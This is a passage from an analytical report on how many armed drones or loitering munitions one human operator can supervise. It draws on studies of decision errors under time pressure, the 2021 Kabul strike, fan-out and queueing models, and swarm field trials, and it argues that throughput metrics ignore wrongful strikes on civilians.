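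Poor images don't always have that effect. When Pleskac and colleagues blurred the objects, students missed more guns (13 per cent instead of 9) but shot slightly fewer unarmed men (10 per cent instead of 12). The results probably differ because blurring removed detail that could make a phone look like a gun, while blending put some enemy camouflage on every friendly figure. A village where fighters and civilians dress alike is closer to the blended-uniform case.

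The effect of fear is less clear. Cantelon and colleagues gave soldiers an electric shock for each mistake in one session and a harmless vibration in the other, and the false-alarm rate barely changed. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* found that the threat of a shock made people faster and more accurate when an opponent drew a gun. In the larger of its two experiments, the threat also made them more likely to shoot when the opponent drew a phone. An operator far from the target has less reason to fear for their own life, but may fear for the troops the target could attack.

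In a realistic police scenario described in *A Reasonable Officer*, 34 of 122 participants made at least one lethal-force error. Twenty-five of them shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone while announcing that they were filming. The phone was in plain view, but the participants had just been through a shooting and had almost no time to take in the phone or the announcement.

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that accurate decisions were associated with looking at the right place at the right time. In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 per cent. Someone supervising six video feeds can't watch one person's hands that closely without neglecting the other five feeds. *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And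 Shooting Performance* (Burke, 2007) also found that shooting performance fell as task demands rose.

Two experiments without weapons come closer to the working conditions of a drone operator, who compares images at a desk. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with time targets of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds. They were less accurate at 4 seconds than at 6, and at 4 and 2 seconds they leaned towards declaring a match. An operator with the same bias, checking faces against a list of wanted fighters, would mistake more innocent people for wanted fighters. Accuracy did not fall steadily, though, and was not reliably worse at 2 seconds than at 8. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that time pressure can also make people rely more on software's answers.

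The other experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people look for dangerous items in X-ray images. Under high time pressure, they searched less of the image before deciding that it contained no dangerous items. An operator checking for civilians near a target has a similar task, because ruling them out requires searching the whole scene. A hurried operator may examine the target well enough but miss a civilian at the edge of the frame.

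Most of these participants had less than ten seconds, and the researchers had decided in advance which answer was right. The participants were not asked to judge whether a wounded man could still fight, or whether an armed man belonged to a fighting force. Their error rates therefore can't be used to estimate error rates in drone strikes, but they are good evidence that hurry and ambiguity cause errors even in tasks much simpler than the operator's.

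### When most people in view are protected

A small false-alarm rate can still put many protected people on a target list if there are few combatants to find. Suppose drones observe 50 combatants and 950 protected people in a town. A hurried review correctly identifies 90 per cent of the combatants, or 45 people, but also marks 5 per cent of the protected people as combatants, or 47.5 people on average. About 51 per cent of the people marked as combatants are therefore protected.

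If a more careful review cuts false alarms to 1 per cent and still identifies 90 per cent of the combatants, it wrongly marks 9.5 protected people as combatants, and the share of marked people who are protected falls to about 17 per cent.

A reviewer who reduces false alarms only by becoming more cautious, without new evidence, will miss more combatants. Cantelon and colleagues use the formula *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms) to measure how well a person tells two groups apart, where *z* converts each rate into a distance on a bell curve. The hurried reviewer's *d′* is about 2.9, and caution alone does not change it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this reviewer would identify only 73 per cent of the combatants. Identifying 90 per cent at that rate requires a *d′* of about 3.6, and therefore better evidence.

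| Review | Combatants marked, of 50 | Protected people marked, of 950 | Protected share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| More cautious, same evidence | 36 | 9.5 | 21% |
| Better evidence | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |

An army under pressure to find targets will dislike the second row because it identifies nine fewer combatants than the hurried review. Extra time is attractive because it may provide the better evidence in the third row.

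The proportion of marked people who are protected depends on the place as well as the reviewer. If 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, as they might be near a trench line, the same hurried review would mark 450 combatants and 25 protected people, so about 5 per cent of those marked would be protected. If an army tested its operators near the trenches and then sent them to watch a town, that proportion could be ten times as high, even if the operators were just as skilled.

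### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours before US forces struck it in the courtyard of a house. The car had no connection to terrorism, and all ten people killed were civilians, seven of them children.

Three days earlier, a deadly attack had struck Kabul's airport, where American troops were completing their withdrawal. According to the investigation documents Krebs examined, the Americans had intelligence reports that the local branch of Islamic State planned another attack using a white Corolla and a motorcycle. Using drones, they then spotted a white Corolla driving to a compound they linked to the group.

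From that point, analysts interpreted what they saw to fit the warning. They described the route of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, as evasive. They took the bags and boxes that men carefully loaded into the car for explosives, and a nearby motorcycle matched the intelligence. When someone shut the gate behind the car at its last stop, analysts thought the courtyard was probably a staging point for the attack.

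American investigators blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out information that supports an existing belief and to read new information as supporting it. They concluded that the strike had broken no law.

This bias can make long surveillance harmful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a car carries a bomb, then makes four observations that are equally likely whether the driver is transporting a bomb or running errands. The odds should stay at 1 to 10. If the analyst instead lets each observation double them, they rise to 16 to 10, a probability of 62 per cent. In another hour of surveillance, the analyst would see more stops and more boxes and become more confident without gaining any evidence about whether the car carries a bomb.

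Most of the eight hours of surveillance was spent on the car. The people in the courtyard came into view only at the end, which left only a few moments to judge who was near the car. Trees and an overhang limited the view, and the video quality made it hard to spot civilians. One analyst saw movement from the house but "did not have time to react".

According to a new intelligence report that arrived after commanders approved the strike, the target would delay the attack until the next day. This made the strike much less urgent, but the people involved did not want to lose sight of the car and went ahead. Krebs found no record of anyone trying to check the licence plate or identify the driver. Either check might have helped more than another hour of overhead video, because it could have proved the analysts wrong.

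Krebs chose cases in which strikes had gone wrong and the military had released its findings, so these cases can't show how often long surveillance prevents a mistake. The Kabul strike shows that it doesn't always prevent one, because people can watch for hours without testing their first idea.

Extra time does not protect civilians when the attacker intends to kill them. Swissinfo's *Warfare rewired* reports that Human Rights Watch has documented Russian pilots using small drones to hunt cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Total civilian deaths from drones include deaths from deliberate attacks like these, so the total is a poor measure of how often operators misjudge what they see.

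### Why no single number of seconds will do

A rule that every operator must watch for ten seconds before approving a strike would be easy to write into software. Ten seconds might be more than enough for a column of tanks in open desert, but it could be far too short for a man lying near a rifle beside a burnt-out truck, because the operator has to see what he does next. He might crawl towards the rifle five seconds after the required time ends, or lie still for an hour. If he lies still, more video from the same angle may add very little, and the operator would do better to move the camera or ask a unit nearby.

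Waiting is also risky, because the two figures with long objects will soon be among the trees, and if they are carrying a mortar, people elsewhere may die. Hard cases need time, since surrender and helplessness often become clear only from what a person does over several seconds or minutes. But the operator also needs a view that can show the difference, and must be willing to drop their first explanation.

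## How does adding systems cut the time for each decision?

A person can work through only one hard judgement at a time, so each added vehicle makes the others wait longer. The fan-out calculation estimates how many vehicles one person can keep working properly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how long each request waits for an answer.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot's performance falls after its operator stops watching it, because the robot eventually drifts off course or stops in front of a tree. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long the operator can leave the robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator must attend to the robot each time it needs attention.

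Each vehicle therefore goes through a cycle of length *NT* + *IT* and needs the operator for *IT* of it. Its attention demand is the fraction *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*). If one vehicle takes a tenth of the operator's time, ten vehicles take all of it, so fan-out is one divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Suppose a loitering munition can search on its own for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's attention. Its fan-out is (9 + 1)/1, or ten. The operator spends the nine minutes on nine other munitions, one minute each, and returns to the first when it needs attention again. If the operator had to steer the munition by hand, its neglect time would be close to zero and its fan-out close to one.

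An engineer can raise fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. In this example, doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds gives a fan-out of 19. For a weapon, the two changes are very different, because halving the interaction time may mean halving the time the operator spends looking at the target.

Neglect time, like the request rate, depends on the environment. Olsen and Goodrich's robot stops sooner where the trees and rocks are closer together. A manufacturer that measures fan-out on an empty range will therefore get a higher number than it would on cluttered ground.

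### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to identical vehicles that work independently. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that it also assumes an ideal operator who never keeps a vehicle waiting, is never idle while one needs help, and always turns to the right vehicle.

Interaction time also changes as the fleet grows. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. They expect the first part to grow with the number of robots and the second with the variety of situations the robots are in. In their experience, entering the command, the part a better touchscreen speeds up, was a minor part of the total.

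Suppose each munition after the first adds four seconds to every interaction. With seven munitions, an interaction takes 84 seconds instead of 60, and the fan-out is (540 + 84)/84, or 7.4. With eight, it takes 88 seconds and the fan-out is 7.1, so one operator can't supervise all eight. An engineer who had timed the interaction with only one munition would have predicted a fan-out of (540 + 60)/60, or 10.

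Neglect time is just as easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it ran before it stopped making progress. These times were much longer than users actually left the robots alone, because users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot to sort out small problems. An operator who distrusts a munition's software will also check on it more often than the manufacturer predicts, which is probably wise when the munition is over a village.

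*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* attributes much of the disagreement between published estimates of operator capacity to studies that combined watching vehicles with intervening. The results of those studies therefore depended on how long and complicated the interventions were.

Vehicles that have to cooperate can need more attention than the formula allows, or much less. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, and can grow faster when they need close coordination, as when two robots push opposite corners of a box. Group commands reduce the effort, and one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles with them in a field experiment in November 2021. However, they reduce the number of movement orders the operator has to give, not the number of judgements about people.

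### Adding the waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for waiting:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT*(*WTI*) + *WT*) + 1

*WT* = Σ*WTQ* + Σ*WTSA*

*FO* is fan-out. *WTQ* is the time a vehicle waits in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. *WTSA* is the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help. *WTI* is the time it waits during an interaction while the operator works out what to do. The brackets in *IT*(*WTI*) mean that interaction time already includes this wait, so the two are not multiplied and *WTI* is not added again.

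For the munition with nine minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction, adding a 40-second wait to each cycle cuts the fan-out from 10 to 6.4, or by 36 per cent. A wait of just under three minutes cuts it to 3.3, or by 67 per cent.

Cummings and Mitchell found falls of the same size in predicted capacity in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones that had to destroy a set of targets on a schedule. Waits averaged 82 seconds during interactions, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because of lost situation awareness. When the researchers put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the operator's planning software.

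The smallest fall, 36 per cent, came under management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing. This should remove most of the waiting, because the drones can proceed without a reply, but operators still failed to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

Lost situation awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. The researchers counted it only when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else. Typically, the operator had forgotten to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or had let it fly into a danger area. These operators had time to deal with the problem but didn't know about it, so faster controls wouldn't have helped much, though a better alarm might have.

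The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. They also come from trials with four drones, and waits would probably be longer with more. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. The formula can't represent complete failure, because its result never drops below one, however long the vehicles wait.

### Approvals as a queue

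Fan-out gives a number of vehicles, but an operator who has to approve strikes needs to know how long each request will wait. Suppose *N* munitions each send λ requests a minute and a review takes *s* minutes on average. The requests then bring in *N*λ*s* minutes of work every minute. This is the operator's utilisation, the share of time taken up by tasks:

ρ = *N*λ*s*

A new request has to wait for the review in progress and for every request already in line. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones, there are on average ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of the new one. Each takes *s* minutes, so

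average wait = ρ*s* / (1 − ρ)

The table works this out for munitions that each send one request every ten minutes, with reviews that average 60 seconds.

| Munitions | Operator's utilisation | Average wait before review | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 15 s | 75 s |
| 4 | 40% | 40 s | 100 s |
| 6 | 60% | 90 s | 150 s |
| 8 | 80% | 240 s | 300 s |
| 9 | 90% | 540 s | 600 s |
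| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Doubling the munitions from four to eight doubles the operator's work but makes the average wait six times as long. Free time is a poor guide to whether the operator can take on another munition, because an operator with eight is still free a fifth of the time, yet adding a ninth would more than double the wait.

After a wait of 240 seconds, the picture of the man beside the burnt-out truck that prompted the request may be out of date. The operator needs to judge the live picture and, if possible, see what happened during the wait. Replaying those minutes would lengthen the review and therefore the queue.

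The limit of ten munitions is the same as the fan-out calculated earlier, since a munition that takes one minute of the operator's time in every ten has a fan-out of ten. At this limit the operator is always busy, which is workable if requests arrive exactly one minute apart and every review takes exactly a minute. If requests arrive at random, there may be none in one minute and three in the next, and the operator can't use the empty minutes to answer requests that haven't arrived yet.

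The table is based on munitions that keep searching and sending new requests while an earlier request waits. If each munition instead stops searching until it gets an answer, the queue can never be longer than the number of munitions. With the same random timing, the average wait is then about 75 seconds for eight munitions and two minutes for ten. The drawback is that munitions circle without searching while they wait.

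If every review took exactly 60 seconds, the waits in the table would halve, to 20 seconds with four munitions and 120 seconds with eight. But review times vary because some targets are harder to judge than others.

The model also leaves out any delay between the operator finishing one request and opening the next. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer through inattention. Adding this effect to a computer simulation of one operator with several vehicles made its predictions more accurate. Real waits at high utilisation are therefore likely to be longer than the formula gives.

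### The 70 per cent rule

Designers often try to keep an operator's utilisation below 70 per cent. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the rule to a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers, in which delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 per cent. A later experiment with people redirecting cruise missiles found that performance got significantly worse above 70 per cent, and a study of drone planning found the same effect.

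The queue formula shows why delays would rise in that range. The average request waits 1.9 times the length of a review at 65 per cent utilisation and three times the length of a review at 75 per cent. The wait increases smoothly, with no sudden jump at 70 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also found no sudden change in their own experiment. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of different lengths between periods of work. The students made errors in about 28 per cent of decisions when they had been busy for a third of the time since the start of their last break, and this rose steadily to about 36 per cent when they had been busy for 90 per cent of that time. Students were busy for an average of 90 per cent of every session, so the experiment can't show how people would perform if they were busy for only 60 per cent of a whole session.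 Still, 70 per cent looks more like a sensible planning figure than a point below which operators are safe.

An army that accepts the rule can work out how long each review may take. Setting ρ to 0.7 gives *s* = 0.7/(*N*λ). With one request per munition every ten minutes, *s* is 420 seconds divided by the number of munitions. The last column applies a different rule, which limits the average wait to 30 seconds.

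| Munitions | Longest average review at 70% utilisation | Average wait with that review | Longest average review if the average wait is 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 105 s | 245 s | 54 s |
| 8 | 52 s | 122 s | 35 s |
| 20 | 21 s | 49 s | 19 s |
| 50 | 8 s | 20 s | 9 s |

With 20 munitions, the operator has just enough time under the 70 per cent rule to judge one person, assuming 20 seconds per judgement, as earlier for people along a tree line. Judging a group of five would take 100 seconds, and only the first row of the table allows that much time. With 50 munitions, the operator has about as long as the West Point cadets had to identify an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail.

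The rule keeps the operator from being overloaded but does little to shorten waits. With four munitions and 105-second reviews, the average request waits more than four minutes for review. An army that wanted the operator to see targets promptly would need the stricter limit in the last column, which cuts the review to 54 seconds. The exception is the row for 50 munitions, where a nine-second review would keep the wait to 30 seconds but push utilisation to about 77 per cent.

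### Requests that expire

Many requests can't wait four minutes, because the target will move out of sight or the munition will run low on battery.

Suppose each request expires after 30 seconds, the veto time in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, unless the operator opens it first. With reviews that average 60 seconds and the same random arrivals, about 20 per cent of requests expire with four munitions, 34 per cent with eight and 59 per cent with twenty. Expired requests leave the queue, so it never grows without limit. This makes overload harder to notice, because an operator who is missing a third of the requests may never see more than one or two on the screen at once.

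Under management by consent, the army may lose those targets. Under management by exception, the expired requests become attacks that nobody reviewed. Eight munitions send 48 requests an hour, so there would be about 16 such attacks an hour.

Operators can reduce the harm by choosing which request to open next. Nehme and Cummings describe handling requests in order of arrival or by priority. An operator could open requests that show people before those that show empty vehicles, or start with the one that will expire soonest. But moving one request forward delays another, and the operator may have to look at both pictures to know which is more urgent.

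### Requests that arrive together

Targets often appear in clusters. A convoy drives under several munitions at once, or a firefight starts and people run out of three buildings.

With four munitions each sending one request every ten minutes, the average wait was 40 seconds. If the same requests arrive in batches of four, the average wait rises to 190 seconds, though the operator is still busy only 40 per cent of the time. Even with no backlog, the last request in a batch must wait for three reviews. An army can stagger the arrival of its bombers, but requests may still arrive together because nobody can schedule when people will walk into view.

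A test that spaces targets evenly will overestimate how many munitions one person can handle. A more useful test would include the worst ten minutes of a real battle, when the operator is most likely to have both fighters and fleeing civilians on screen.

### Requests that share a target

Several munitions may also report the same object. Suppose eight munitions fly in pairs, with both members of each pair watching the same ground. If the software recognises the duplicates and merges them, the operator gets as many requests as four munitions would send, and the average wait falls from 240 seconds to 40. The army also gains less from the extra four munitions than it may think. Olsen and Goodrich similarly argue that when robots need to reach a target, sending several to the same one is pointless.

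If the software doesn't merge the duplicates, the operator has to answer twice. The operator may give the second answer from memory, without looking again at a target that may have changed since the first.

A single request can also contain several people. With four munitions and 20-second reviews, enough for one tank or one person in the earlier example, the average wait is 3 seconds. If each request contains five people and takes 100 seconds to review, the average wait is 200 seconds. Making the reviews five times as long makes the wait about 65 times as long, even with the same number of munitions and requests.

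An operator may have to act on the same target more than once. Researchers at a US Navy centre modelled this as a network of queues, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, one operator protects an oil platform with a mixed fleet. The operator assigns a boat to inspect an unknown contact, looks at the picture and, if the contact is an enemy, assigns an underwater vehicle and then orders the attack. Each of these four actions can wait behind other work.

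Careful judgement produces the same kind of repeat work. If an operator decides after a quarter of all reviews that the target needs another look in a minute or two, the average request takes 1.33 reviews. With four munitions, the average wait before each review rises from 40 seconds to about 69. With eight, the operator has 107 per cent of a full workload and falls steadily behind. An operator with four munitions has time to look again at a man who might be surrendering, but one with eight can do so regularly only by rushing other decisions or letting requests expire.

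### Good performance for whom?

Fan-out measures how many vehicles are doing what somebody wants. Performance might mean a robot's speed towards a goal, or whether a drone is on course and on time. These are reasonable measures for machines that search a building or carry supplies. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of drones that inspect buildings, cites fan-out as the measure researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can control. If a rushed operator misses part of a wall, a drone can go back and inspect it.

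A strike on the wrong person can't be corrected in that way, and the formula includes no penalty for it. If neglect time is nine minutes, an operator who approves every request after five seconds has a fan-out of (540 + 5)/5, or 109. An operator who spends a minute on each request has a fan-out of ten. By this measure the first operator is about eleven times as capable, even if the second needs the extra 55 seconds to notice that a man is wounded.

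Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that using interaction time to measure efficiency implies that shorter interactions are better, which isn't always true. They suggest also measuring how well the robot performs during and after an interaction. For a weapon, these measures would still be incomplete, because a munition can perform perfectly and hit the wrong person.

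Neglect time can be misleading too. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer, which raises fan-out even though the robot takes longer to reach its goal. Similarly, a munition waiting for approval may circle safely for ten minutes without attention, which gives it a long neglect time, but the information about the person below can be out of date in ten seconds.

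Nehme and Cummings acknowledge that neither version of the formula is tied to the performance of the whole system. They describe an alternative that finds the number of drones with the lowest total cost, balancing the targets missed with too few drones against the expense of running too many. This is an improvement, but an army that used it to choose a supervision ratio would be ignoring false alarms, because the total doesn't include targets wrongly attacked.

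Performance can improve on some measures while getting worse on others. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that in the four-drone trials, management by exception did best on several measures but led to more mistaken destruction of friendly targets.

For armed drones, a better definition of capacity would be the largest number of munitions one operator can supervise while keeping both wrongful approvals and missed targets below stated limits. Neglect and interaction times aren't enough to determine that number because they don't measure whether decisions were right. To find it, researchers would have to test operators on realistic scenes that include wounded fighters and armed civilians, with requests arriving in bunches, and add munitions until the errors exceeded the limits.

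## What happened when operators were tested with more vehicles?

Published limits on how many vehicles one operator can supervise range from two or three to more than a hundred. The low limits come from tests in which operators had to interpret video, and the high ones from tests in which software interpreted the scene and operators decided where to send groups of vehicles. Most of the experiments measured workload or the number of targets found, so they are little help in estimating how often a busy operator would approve an attack on a protected person.

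### One to four video feeds

An operator who takes on more drone feeds may keep finding the same share of targets while wrongly marking many more objects. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports this result in one of four experiments with staff at a US Air Force base. In that experiment, 24 people watched one, two or four one-minute clips at once, filmed by a small drone from 150 feet. They clicked when they saw an object matching one of six photographs, and also had to count man-made objects.

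Participants found about 75 per cent of the targets however many clips they watched, but their average number of false alarms over eight trials rose from 1.4 with one clip to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four. The number per clip hardly changed, so they probably weren't getting less careful. There were no more real targets with four clips than with one, but participants had four times as much footage in which to make mistakes.

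Each person saw about four targets at each level and found about three. But the share of marked objects that were wrong rose from roughly 30 per cent with one clip to roughly 60 per cent with four. An army that counted only the targets found would conclude that the three extra feeds did not harm performance. The operators might not notice the extra errors either, because their average confidence fell only from 3.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

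In the next experiment, extra feeds led to missed targets instead. Eighteen people watched simulated five-minute flights, each passing above 250 parked vehicles, and looked for the ten with an open tailgate. Someone watching four feeds saw 1,000 vehicles, more than three a second. Participants found 97.5 per cent of the targets with one feed, 96 per cent with two and 91 per cent with four. False alarms were rare throughout, perhaps because the images were clean and an open tailgate is easy to define. Participants' workload scores rose from 11 to 56 on a questionnaire that combines six ratings, including mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

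When Carretta and colleagues tested sixteen people with real footage, false alarms reappeared. Participants found 78 per cent of targets with one feed and 68 per cent with four, and their average number of false alarms rose from 1.4 to 2.6. The two conditions used different footage, so the extra feeds may not explain the whole difference. The comparison of window sizes was fairer. With four feeds, participants averaged 3.3 false alarms with small windows and 1.9 with large ones, but found the same share of targets with both. Shrinking the windows to fit more drones on a screen could therefore increase false alarms without changing the hit rate.

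In that experiment, a target stayed on screen for an average of 2.6 seconds. Time on screen predicted whether people would find a target, but target size did not. The researchers suggested having someone confirm each target from a snapshot or short clip when the windows have to be small. They warned that this would delay reports and might cause more misses, because confirming one target takes attention away from finding the next.

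Experience doesn't remove the limit on how many vehicles an operator can supervise. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested ten experienced military operators of drones and other sensors. When two drones followed the same vehicle, operators kept it locked in view 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent with one drone. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up.

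The same ten operators then each had to guard a building, follow a suspicious car and scan a shoreline using three drones. Each four-minute scenario had eight events, none of them simultaneous. Seven operators gave up before the end. A second drone on the same target had made a single job easier, but with three drones in different places, operators had to keep track of three separate situations.

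### Eight to 24 vehicles

Olsen and Wood's simulated robots needed less interpretation. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that users gave each robot a goal in a search task, and that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task, so eight is not a general human limit.

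The limit of 12 vehicles mentioned earlier, which Porat and colleagues also cite, comes from Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 study of operators redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators chose which missile should go to which target, a task closer to scheduling than to target discrimination. The limit therefore doesn't show how many live pictures of people an operator could judge.

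The fourth Air Force experiment tested up to 16 simulated munitions. Twelve men studied still laser images of targets, gave each target a high or low priority and assigned munitions to the targets. When they assigned the munitions by hand, they took an average of 39 seconds to plan an attack with four, 61 seconds with eight and 105 seconds with 16. The time per munition fell from about ten seconds to less than seven. Almost every munition hit a target, but the results have no category for objects that nobody should attack, so they can't show whether participants in a hurry would have approved an attack on one.

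Participants planned faster when software coordinated the munitions, but more time passed between authorisation and impact. In that time the situation could change, for example if a fighter surrendered. The software held back every munition until the participant had authorised all of them, and it sent some by longer routes so that they would arrive together. With 16 munitions, the last one struck an average of 148 seconds after authorisation, compared with 75 seconds under manual control.

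Porat and colleagues also tested how many drones a person could monitor for technical faults. With a paper checklist, five experienced operators found even five drones exhausting and took five minutes to check each one. A display that marked faulty readings let them monitor about 15, though in one version they felt they were losing control when the seventeenth was added. When they also had graphs for tracing the cause of each fault, they managed only about ten, because the tracing took up their attention. Running missions requires working out what is happening on the ground, which is much more work than noticing a warning light, and the same team concluded that one operator could do it with at most three drones.

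*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a sudden change in the number of drones matters as well as the number itself. In the experiment, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one that vanished partway through. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but when eight or more were added, accuracy was lower than when the swarm stayed the same size.

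Removing two drones from a swarm brought less relief than expected. Participants tended to report more workload afterwards than when the swarm had been at the smaller size all along. An army that hands one operator's munitions to a colleague mid-battle should therefore expect the colleague to do worse at first than a test with a constant number would predict. The colours stood in for keeping track of drones, so the experiment didn't test judgements about targets.

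### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 at a mock town on an American army base. Two people took turns as swarm commander. Both had helped develop the system and spent three to eight hours a week using its interface. On the main test days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones, and shifts lasted up to three and a half hours.

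The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with icons for the vehicles. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander decided when to start each part. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes. Adams told Oregon State University that one person can't drive so many vehicles individually, and compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play.

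DARPA's exercise was a serious test of directing a swarm through a town, but it left out the hardest part of target discrimination. Nobody had to judge by looking whether a person was a fighter, a civilian or someone too badly wounded to fight. DARPA used printed square patterns, which a computer can read easily, to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants and explosive devices. A robot's camera read the pattern, and software looked up its meaning in a table. If the pattern stood for a hostile fighter, an icon appeared in the commander's headset with a ring showing how far the threat reached.

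Other team members did much of the work of supporting the swarm, including setting out the robots, changing batteries, watching for safety problems and running the software that passed on the commander's orders. Many vehicles were quickly disabled in the scenario, so the number working at any moment was probably often lower than the number deployed.

### How the researchers estimated workload

Workload is how much a task demands of a person. Adams and colleagues divided it into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical parts. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used the latest 30 seconds of readings to estimate the parts the sensors covered. The researchers combined all five parts into a score from 0 to 100, updated every five seconds. They counted 60 or more as overload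 and 25 or less as underload, which can also harm performance.

According to the summary of their paper, workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but in the detailed results 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates were in the overload range, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Both can be true if the commanders crossed the threshold many times but only briefly. When people are supervising weapons, half an hour of overload could still matter a great deal, because overload is most likely when several things happen at once.

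The true figure could be higher or lower. The researchers couldn't measure visual workload because an eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset. They instead used an average value from a model of a different task, so a commander's visual score didn't depend on how much they had to look at. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average. They had trained the neural networks on people supervising a single simulated aircraft, not a swarm.

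The missing visual measurement is the most serious of these problems for applying the result to armed drones, because operators discriminate between targets mainly by looking. The exercise supports the claim that a trained person can direct about 100 robots through group orders and avoid overload most of the time, but not that the person could check what each robot was about to attack.

### Does a second operator help?

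Adding a second operator can make the work much less demanding without greatly increasing how much gets done. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people working alone and 32 working in pairs search for explosives with simulated robots. With six robots, people working alone found an average of five bombs in 20 minutes, and pairs found about seven. When they had 14 robots and also had to find buried mines, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found about 30.

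The second person seems to have added little because the pairs ran short of useful work. There were only five buildings to search, and the remaining mines were harder to find once the obvious ones were gone. But in the 14-robot task, people in pairs answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. They also controlled over a third fewer robots each.

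The spare time that a second operator provides could be the main benefit for target discrimination, because it lets somebody look again at a doubtful target. An army that measured only output might reassign that operator. Whetten and colleagues also found that pairs who divided the mine-clearing robots unevenly found more mines, which suggests that one person should take clear responsibility for each type of work.

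Without such a division, operators can duplicate each other's work. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator who had three drones and extra software tools. The team missed 1 per cent of vehicles entering or leaving a building, and the single operator missed 3 per cent. However, the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, and the single operator did so in 8 per cent. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operator took three and a half. In a strike mission, a duplicate report could lead to a second munition being fired at people the first had already wounded.

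With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored the fourth feed. Teams of four talked constantly and took a long time to coordinate. The researchers then designed a display that showed which drone had the best view of each operator's target, to make swapping drones easier. For armed drones, the team would also need to agree on who had checked a target and who could call off the strike. If two operators each assume that the other has checked, the target is less likely to be checked than if one operator had sole responsibility.

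### Software that watches the operator

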